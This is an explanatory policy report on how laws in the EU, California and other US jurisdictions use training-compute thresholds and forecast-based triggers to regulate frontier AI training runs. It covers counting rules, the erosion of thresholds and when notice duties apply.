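# Trajectory-based triggers for regulating AI training runs

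## What a regulatory trigger is and how a training run unfolds

A regulatory trigger is the condition that makes a duty in a law or policy apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that the state's governor commissioned, gives an example from banking: a United States bank with $250 billion or more in total assets counts as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve watches it more closely. Laws on advanced artificial intelligence need a trigger because their heavier duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing a model for dangerous capabilities, would make little sense for the many firms and universities that train small models. Most of these laws use a fixed amount of training compute as the trigger, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

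A law can instead base its duties on where development is heading. Those duties might depend on what a developer expects a training run to produce, the stage the run has reached, how far the model is from the best models of the day, or the pace of progress in the field. "Trajectory trigger" is an umbrella label for all such conditions. Statutes don't use the term, but some of these triggers are already in force. How well any of them can work depends on what a developer or regulator can know at each stage of a model's development.

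### From booked chips to updates

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Work on it starts well before training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, puts the start soon after the developer deploys the previous generation. The developer decides roughly how large the project will be and reserves the chips. In a recital to the AI Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), EU legislators describe this as "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources".

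Engineers usually do small trial runs next. They use these to compare data mixes and training settings cheaply, and to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a larger model's error or performance from its compute, data and size.

The next stage is pre-training, the large run that gives the model its general abilities. The developer feeds text, and often images and audio, through the model in small units called tokens (a token of text is a word or part of one). The model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly more accurate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch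 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then post-train it for use, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human ratings or, in mathematics and coding, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results.

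In a small project, post-training uses little of the compute. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a model far below the frontier in size, records about 235,000 hours of chip time for pre-training and about 4,000 for post-training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at the frontier, reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pre-training, and so has the computing power a finished model uses to answer a question.

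The developer next connects the model to other software, such as web search and content filters, and puts it to use, sometimes first among its own staff. Outsiders know little about this internal use, and a rule that applies only from public release does not cover it. After release, the developer updates the model, often by fine-tuning it further, so capabilities accumulate over successive rounds without a new pre-training run. The stages also overlap, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission addresses this by starting a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run and treating all later work by the same provider as work on the same model.

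### Counting a run in FLOP

Regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is a total, whereas chip makers quote a speed, FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

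The usual estimate for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects the work that each token causes. On the way forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, or four more operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, which is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand A100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about twelve weeks over it.

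This is an approximation, and its imprecision can determine which side of a legal threshold a run falls on. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8 for the constant and adopts 6. Across that range, the estimate for the example run goes from 7.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which spans the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token, so for them N is the number of active parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report that follows this convention, also leaves reinforcement learning out of the figure for its own model, so published totals may not all cover the same stages.

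A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The main difficulty is estimating that share, known as utilisation. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, using a separate utilisation rate for each training stage gave an estimate about 2.2 times higher than a flat 30% rate would have.

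Both methods work on planned figures as well as final ones. A developer that has fixed its parameter count and token budget, or booked its chips for a set number of weeks, can estimate the run's compute before it starts.

### The parts of a trigger

*The California Report* defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. For AI rules, it helps to separate four parts: the quantity measured, the value it is compared with, when the duty begins to apply, and what the duty requires.

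The measure can be a property of the developer (headcount, revenue), the resources used to build the model (training compute, money), the model itself (test results) or its impact (number of users). In practice, compute is the most common measure. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing compute-threshold regimes, found that all of them attach obligations to training compute and none to inference, which is running a model after training.

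The threshold can be a number in a statute, a number that an agency may revise, or a comparison with other models. The duty can range from filing a short notice to completing a full risk assessment or even waiting for permission. A better measure can justify a more demanding duty. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter to bring models to the regulator's attention and prompt testing. They would generally use better evidence to decide which safeguards the developer must keep. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk have distinct functions and cannot replace one another.

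Lawmakers can choose when a rule applies separately from what it measures. A law that counts compute could apply only once the count has passed the threshold, or as soon as the run begins. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers developers that have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, applied even earlier, to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model. The EU requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. A compute rule can therefore apply before a model reaches the threshold, based on a forecast of the final count.

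A capability rule can also depend on a forecast. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law and AI, describes an early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed in amended form. That version covered any model trained with so much compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Capability is harder to forecast than compute, because a developer can forecast compute from its own budget but also needs a reliable way to predict what a model trained with that compute will be able to do.

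### Level triggers and trajectory triggers

A level trigger fires when a measured quantity passes a fixed value. A trajectory trigger depends on where development is heading or how it is moving, not just on whether a fixed value has been reached. The table compares the level trigger with the four kinds of trajectory trigger, using simplified examples, some of them hypothetical.

| Trigger | It fires when | Example |
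|---|---|---|
| Level | a measured quantity passes a fixed value | A developer must publish a safety plan once it has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. |
| Projection | a developer plans or expects a run to end above a legal line | A developer must notify the regulator within two weeks of learning that a run will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. |
| Stage | development reaches a set point, such as a doubling of compute or a new training phase | A developer must repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities each time the run's compute doubles. |
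| Frontier-relative | a model comes within a set distance of the most advanced models | An auditor must examine any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. |
| Rate | capability or research progress speeds up beyond a stated pace | Developers must report to the government if the difficulty of the software tasks that AI agents can complete starts to double every three months. |

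The example for the frontier-relative trigger uses the definition of frontier AI from Brundage and colleagues' proposal for audits. A baseline for the rate example is the estimate, cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can accomplish doubles about every seven months.

Actual rules combine these kinds of trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a level trigger, and adds a projection trigger for the notice. But it defines those capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", which is a frontier-relative test, and the European Commission expects what counts as high-impact to change as models improve. *Certified Safe* combines a projection trigger with stages. A developer reports its planned compute at the end of the planning phase,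 and only projects planned to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP go on to the remaining checks.

### What anyone can know before the model exists

The case for looking ahead is that some duties are useful only before a model exists, when nobody can test its capabilities. *The California Report* gives the example of rules on training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it discovers only after deployment that they applied to it. Security duties also need to apply during training, since a thief can copy the parameters as soon as they are worth having. The clearest example is any duty to judge whether a run should go ahead at all. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first give notice of planned frontier runs and, as risks rise, submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. That argument would have to draw on expected capabilities,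 because there would not yet be a model to test.

The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because developers can save and test snapshots of a model during pre-training. But a snapshot may be much less capable than the finished product. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Uncertainty about capabilities can remain even after training ends. In recital 111 of the AI Act, EU legislators accept that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market".

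Legislators have put up with compute largely for this reason. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they defend it because a first filter must rely on something developers can measure easily and early. Capability tests and risk estimates currently don't meet that condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the wider problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments may impose ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

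A trigger based on a forecast gives regulators more time to act, but it is less certain and can be harder to enforce. After a run has finished, a regulator may be able to check the developer's figure against the records of the data centre that hosted it, but a forecast depends mostly on plans that only the developer can see. *The California Report* warns, from experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, that a policy may fail when the regulated company alone decides whether it is in scope. A forecast-based trigger relies on the developer's judgement in this way, when outsiders have the least information to check it against.

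## Fixed compute thresholds and how compute is counted

The compute thresholds in today's AI laws are level triggers, and most are set at one of two values. In the European Union, the strictest duties on general-purpose models begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. American lawmakers have mostly chosen 10²⁶ FLOP. Comparing the two directly is misleading because they have different legal effects and counting rules.

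### The thresholds and their legal effect

The lower of the EU's two compute thresholds, 10²³ FLOP, is a rule of thumb that the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The model must also generate language, or turn text into images or video, so a model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules however much compute its developer used.

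The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines.

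A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission, by arguing that its model, exceptionally, falls short of the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the provider, who should include benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them. The provider can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a capable model with good safeguards still poses risks that its provider has to manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold therefore mainly determines who has to make the argument, and the underlying test is how the model compares with the most advanced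 ones.

California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The definition covers a model above that threshold even if it turns out to be weak, and it excludes a strong model trained with less compute. New York adopted the same threshold in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). All three states require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Illinois also requires annual outside audits from 2028 and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). A Utah bill with the same threshold failed in the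 state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress is also considering a 10²⁶ threshold, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms the figure. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Trahan (D-Massachusetts) sponsor the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page records that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. A week later no new bill text had appeared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

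The same article describes the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would instead cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, if they also earn enough revenue. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the compute needed to reach the threshold rises without any amendment, which would not happen with a threshold in FLOP.

The American threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. According to Heim and Koessler, companies developing or planning to develop a model with more than 10²⁶ training operations had to tell the government, report how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The order also set a separate reporting threshold for large computing clusters, measured in operations per second, which applied whether or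 not the owner trained anything. The states kept the training threshold after the order was rescinded, but President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models sets no compute figure, as Mondaq notes, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

### What goes into the total

Two developers could build identical models and report different compute totals, depending on what they count. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. The European Commission has generalized this list into a rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

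Under its rule for synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it could not have picked the ten without the rest. The rule covers only synthetic data that the developer keeps private, since a developer may be unable to tell publicly available synthetic data from anything else on the internet.

The Commission also excludes compute that improves a model only indirectly. This includes compute used for testing, red-teaming, exploratory experiments that yield only lessons for the engineers, and training reward models, the separate models that score outputs during reinforcement learning. Most importantly, when a developer uses distillation to train a "student" model to imitate a more capable "teacher", the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total.

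California's shorter rule, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes in the total the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has nearly the same formula. Neither definition mentions synthetic data, teacher models or reward models. Because the definitions use "shall include" or "includes", a regulator might argue that the lists are not exhaustive and that synthetic data counts too, but a developer could just as well argue the opposite.

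Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They give three reasons: scaling-law research relates performance to pre-training compute, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model), and developers fine-tune the same model so often that remeasuring each time would be impractical.

The table applies these approaches to a hypothetical model. Its developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, along with some private synthetic data and an older, larger teacher model.

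| Compute spent on | Amount (10²⁴ FLOP) | Pre-training only | California's wording, read narrowly | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Training a reward model | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the teacher | 40.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **51.0** | **7.0** | **9.5** | **10.5** |

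Only the EU's method puts this model above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The total compute that went into the model is about five times the EU figure, and most of the difference comes from the teacher model.

Compute estimates are also subject to measurement error. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about such errors because training compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate the largest runs grow by 30% in about ten weeks, so a small error changes when a leading developer crosses the threshold but hardly affects whether it does. The error matters more for a developer that intends to stay just below the threshold.

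The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by training at lower precision. California and the House bill count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so switching to integer arithmetic does not lower the total either.

### Where a run begins and ends

A forecast of a run's final compute needs a starting point and an endpoint. The counting rules define both, but a developer can influence where those points fall.

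The European Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, but compute used before that run can also count. The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts, even if the developer generated the data months earlier. If the developer starts from the parameters of an existing model, or merges several models, the compute that went into those parameters counts too. A company that keeps training the same parameters for years therefore has to count all the compute it has used on them. If it distils the old model into a new one instead, the compute used to train the old model doesn't count, even though distillation also passes on the old model's abilities.

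The count also has no fixed end, because a provider's own updates count as work on the same model. The Commission therefore tells providers to monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle. If the hypothetical model in the table had started with a smaller reinforcement-learning run, it could have used 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gone on sale below the threshold. An update of 6 × 10²³ FLOP a year later would then take it over the threshold without a new pre-training run, and users might notice only a routine improvement.

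The count works differently when another company does the extra training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model's capabilities or risks significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It made the limit relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified model is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties.

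If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a modifier would become a provider after using more than a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be a provider if the original developer had kept its compute secret and the company couldn't estimate it, but not if the figure were public. This result is odd, although it gives modifiers a reason to ask the developer for the figure.

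The rule also applies to each modification separately. Three companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider. If the original provider had done the same work, all of the added compute would have counted. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come near the limit today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

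SB 53 has no such fraction. It covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical specification, according to the text at Counsel Stack. On a literal reading, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations of its own. The House bill omits the quoted words, so it is less clear how it treats such companies.

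For a trajectory trigger, these boundary rules must be settled before any forecasting. A projection trigger depends on a forecast of total compute, so someone must first decide whether that total includes next year's update. A stage trigger that fires at each doubling of compute needs a starting figure. If distillation resets that figure to zero, a developer's successive models can become steadily more capable while each one, taken separately, appears to be a small new project.

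### Why lawmakers chose compute

The argument for compute thresholds relies on a series of correlations. More training compute predicts lower loss, the error a model makes when it predicts data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm, through misuse or because more people rely on it. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is imperfect.

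Compute's main advantage is still that it is available earlier than test results, which require a model, and user numbers, which require customers. It is also easy to calculate, and a developer that uses less of it to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which is the threshold's purpose. Techniques that achieve more with less compute weaken this argument, but Heim and Koessler regard them as gradual progress in the field and distinguish them from evasion by a particular company.

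Outsiders can also check the figure against a data centre's records without learning anything about the model's design. But the more refined the counting rules become, the less outsiders can verify from these records. A record that 10,000 chips ran for a month isn't enough to tell whether they were producing synthetic data, which counts in the EU, or running failed experiments, which don't. Counting only pre-training would make checking easier, but it would leave out much of what makes recent models capable.

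Compute thresholds also spare small developers from regulation, because larger training runs cost more. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes this argument most fully. It responds to critics, including California's governor, who had asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead of its computing cost. The essay argues that somebody has to decide which systems to examine, and that without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford these tests, and most of the tests would be on models that nobody expected to be dangerous.

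The essay therefore treats compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do, and would let regulators impose restrictions only on the basis of test results. As their one exception, Heim and Koessler would let a regulator require precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

Supporters of this defence acknowledge its limits. Transformer applies it only to "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but that the largest may soon acquire, such as giving real help in building a biological weapon. Compute thresholds do little about racial bias or fake sexual images, which smaller models can also produce.

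### Criticisms and replies

The best-known academic critic of compute thresholds is the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Heim and Koessler summarise her 2024 paper as questioning whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warning that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They concede that she identifies real difficulties, but reply that she misjudges what the thresholds are for and describes the existing laws inaccurately. A crude proxy would be indefensible if crossing a threshold led straight to a ban, but a false alarm imposes a moderate burden when it leads to a notification and a set of tests.

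That reply works well for weak models above the threshold but much less well for capable models below it, because models that the filter misses are never sent for testing. Newer training methods have made these missed models the more serious problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined the problem with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute and the total tracked capability fairly well, but that relationship has since weakened.

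One cause is reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when it answered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Epoch also cites a single model, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

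A plain sum of operations counts all of this compute equally. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds 8% more compute for reasoning training, the total rises to 9.7 × 10²⁴. That is still below the EU threshold, although the model may have improved a great deal. Legislators could give reasoning compute a higher weight, but nobody yet knows what the weight should be, and it would probably depend on how good the underlying model was.

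The growth of reinforcement learning makes the cumulative counts used in the EU and California a better choice than counting only pre-training. Heim and Koessler wrote that post-training was too small to matter, and the figures supported them at the time. R1-Zero's share, a fifth, is already above the highest they mentioned for a language model. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of the pre-training total, one more tenfold increase makes the two about equal. Growth that fast cannot last once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's budget, but a rule that ignored reasoning training would miss a large share of the compute used.

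Distillation is a harder problem for compute thresholds. Epoch gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. The same ratio may not hold for today's largest models, but if it did, the student of a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher would need only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below every threshold for advanced models. Distillation is already used for major models, including the smaller Llama 4 models, which Meta distilled from a much larger one called Behemoth.

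The usual defence is that the teacher had to be trained first, so its developer should already be in scope. This works when one company owns both models and the law covers models kept for internal use. SB 53 applies to a developer once it has begun training a frontier model, whereas the AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market. The European Commission interprets that phrase to include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, which might cover a teacher, but its guidelines don't address the case directly. Counting the teacher's full compute for each student would go too far, since it would treat a tiny model for mobile phones like the much larger model it came from. A more workable rule might require developers to name the teacher when they report a student, and let the regulator decide whether to test it.

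Synthetic data raises a similar but milder difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which it considers an extreme case. The EU's count would include this compute if the data stayed private. But developers now also use models to build reinforcement learning environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and to filter and annotate existing data. The general rule that everything contributing to capability counts may cover this work, but providers will have to interpret it themselves.

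A count of training compute misses improvements made after training. A model performs better when its developer gives it software tools or more computing power for each answer, and Epoch cites Claude Code, a product that makes Anthropic's general model a much stronger programmer. Transformer suggests that regulators could also count inference compute, or could cover models that perform as well as those above the threshold, though it calls the second option "a bit of a fudge". Counting inference compute would make a threshold much less convenient, because a developer cannot know before training how much compute its customers will use for each answer.

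According to the Transformer essay, secret frontier runs are very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. That seems right for an entire run. A more realistic worry is that a developer leaves something disputable out of its total, especially near the threshold and where the developer's own judgement is the standard. Compute is more objective than most alternatives, but companies still judge for themselves whether they are in scope. The EU reduces this problem by requiring a provider that notifies to explain how it reached its estimate, but a provider whose estimate comes out just below the threshold sends no notice.

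Epoch AI would still use compute to find models that deserve a closer look. It grants that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear first among the biggest spenders. It recommends research into better compute metrics, more use of capability tests, and more attention to particular applications and to companies as a whole. Heim and Koessler would use compute for the same purpose, and they differ from Epoch AI mainly on how long it will remain good enough for that.

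### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Even if training methods stayed broadly the same, a fixed threshold would lose its original meaning. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. The time until it needs only a tenth as much is

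t = ln 10 / ln g

If efficiency improves threefold each year, the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, the American threshold, could be matched with 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and 10²⁵, the European threshold, a few weeks later. After that, an equally capable model could be trained with less compute than either threshold.

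The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is an assumption. The tenfold drop would take 3.3 years if efficiency only doubled each year, and 1.7 years if it quadrupled. A single smooth rate is also a simplification, because a new method may bring a large gain all at once or help with mathematics far more than with biology.

Erosion weakens a threshold much less for the first developer to reach a new ability than for those that follow. Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, other developers could reproduce the skill with 10²⁶ FLOP a year later, and with 10²⁵ after a little over three years. The threshold would cover the first model, and the regulator would have about a year to test it and decide what to do before equally capable models began to fall outside the law. Transformer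 defends thresholds only for that first appearance and leaves open how to deal with the ability once it spreads to smaller models.

Regulators could change the threshold, but it is unclear whether they should raise or lower it. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it: regulators may learn that models just above the threshold pose little risk, and cheaper computing will bring in smaller companies that find the duties more burdensome. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. According to Epoch AI, periodic updates could account for better pre-training methods if those were the only change. Updates work poorly for distillation and reasoning training, which make the capability that a given amount of compute represents vary from model to model. A threshold low enough to cover a capable distilled model would also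 cover many ordinary models trained from scratch with the same compute.

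## Duties that begin before a training run is finished

A law can impose duties on a developer before its training run reaches a compute threshold, if a forecast of the run's final total is enough to trigger them. The EU and California both have such triggers in force. A bill before Congress may also contain one, depending on how a court would read its definitions. The rules differ in what a developer must know or intend for the duties to apply, and in how much it must then do.

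### When notice falls due in the EU

Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act sets a two-week limit for notice. The two weeks can start before a model meets the compute threshold, once "it becomes known that it will be met", but the Act does not specify who has to know this or how certain they must be.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Because providers reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. The threshold is cumulative, so the estimate must include any planned post-training. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify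 the Commission.

Under this test, a provider cannot delay the notice by not doing the calculation. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider could argue in court that "known" requires actual knowledge. The phrase "reasonably likely" also has no numerical threshold. A developer might plan to add a large round of reinforcement learning only if early test results disappoint, and put the chance of that at 40%. The guidelines don't make clear whether it would have to notify.

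Providers may have to notify the Commission before they start training a model, and therefore before the model's lifecycle, as the Commission defines it, has begun. When the rules took effect in August 2025, the Commission expected notices within two weeks even from providers that were only planning to train a systemic-risk model for the EU market.

The notice is short. The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures, explains the method, describes any approximations and submits the notice through a secure EU platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 doesn't require the provider to wait for an answer, so training can start while officials are still reading the notice.

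For now, only a training run's compute can trigger the duty to notify the Commission. A developer that expects an unusually efficient run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the best models in the world does not have to report that forecast. The Commission could designate the model later, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it would first have to learn about the model.

The EU's 2026 revision of the AI Act appears to have left the notice rule in place. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the rules on general-purpose models remain, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no changes to Article 52. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, since the Commission published them on 18 July 2025 and its website still offered that version in late August 2026.

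Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the provider. The provider's other duties then date back to the moment the model met the threshold.

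### When the full duties start

Notifying takes little work. The more demanding duties, such as assessing systemic risks and securing the model against theft, apply once the model meets the legal condition for systemic risk. This usually happens when the run's cumulative compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, although a model that already matched the most advanced ones would qualify sooner.

Under the EU AI Act, months can pass between a provider notifying the Commission that a training run will cross the compute threshold and the run crossing it. During this time, the provider may not yet be under the Act's special security duty. This is a weakness, because a model at 90% of the threshold is nearly as attractive to a thief as one just above it. Lawmakers could fix it by making the security duty start with the notice, without changing when the other duties start.

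The Commission reads the Act as imposing duties before release, relying on recitals that call for risk management and security along the model's "entire lifecycle". Some of the Act's definitions, read on their own, might suggest that no duty applies before release. They exclude models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and they define a provider as someone who places a model on the market. A developer that never intends to put its model on the EU market does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the notification duty as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market".

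An early notice also brings forward a deadline in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance. Signatories have four weeks from notification to settle their safety framework, the document that describes how they will assess and manage systemic risks. A company that forecasts half a year ahead that it will cross the threshold may therefore need its framework before much of the training has happened. A company that already has a framework from an earlier model will find this easy.

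### Using a forecast to get out

A provider that contests the presumption before its model exists must rely on forecasts, such as benchmark scores predicted from scaling analyses. The Commission strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to capability, including the model's architecture, the number of training examples, the methods for choosing data, and the tools the model will use.

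The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This becomes harder the further the planned compute exceeds the threshold, because the Commission considers the size of the excess. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond.

Notifying early may also put a provider at a disadvantage. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, but the model may not be ready for another eight months. A forecast that it will match today's best models would count against the provider, even if competitors are likely to be well ahead by release.

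A provider gains little from an optimistic forecast that turns out to be wrong. The European Commission explains that if it rejects the provider's arguments, the full duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If it accepts them and the model then scores far above its predicted results, the provider would probably have to notify the Commission again.

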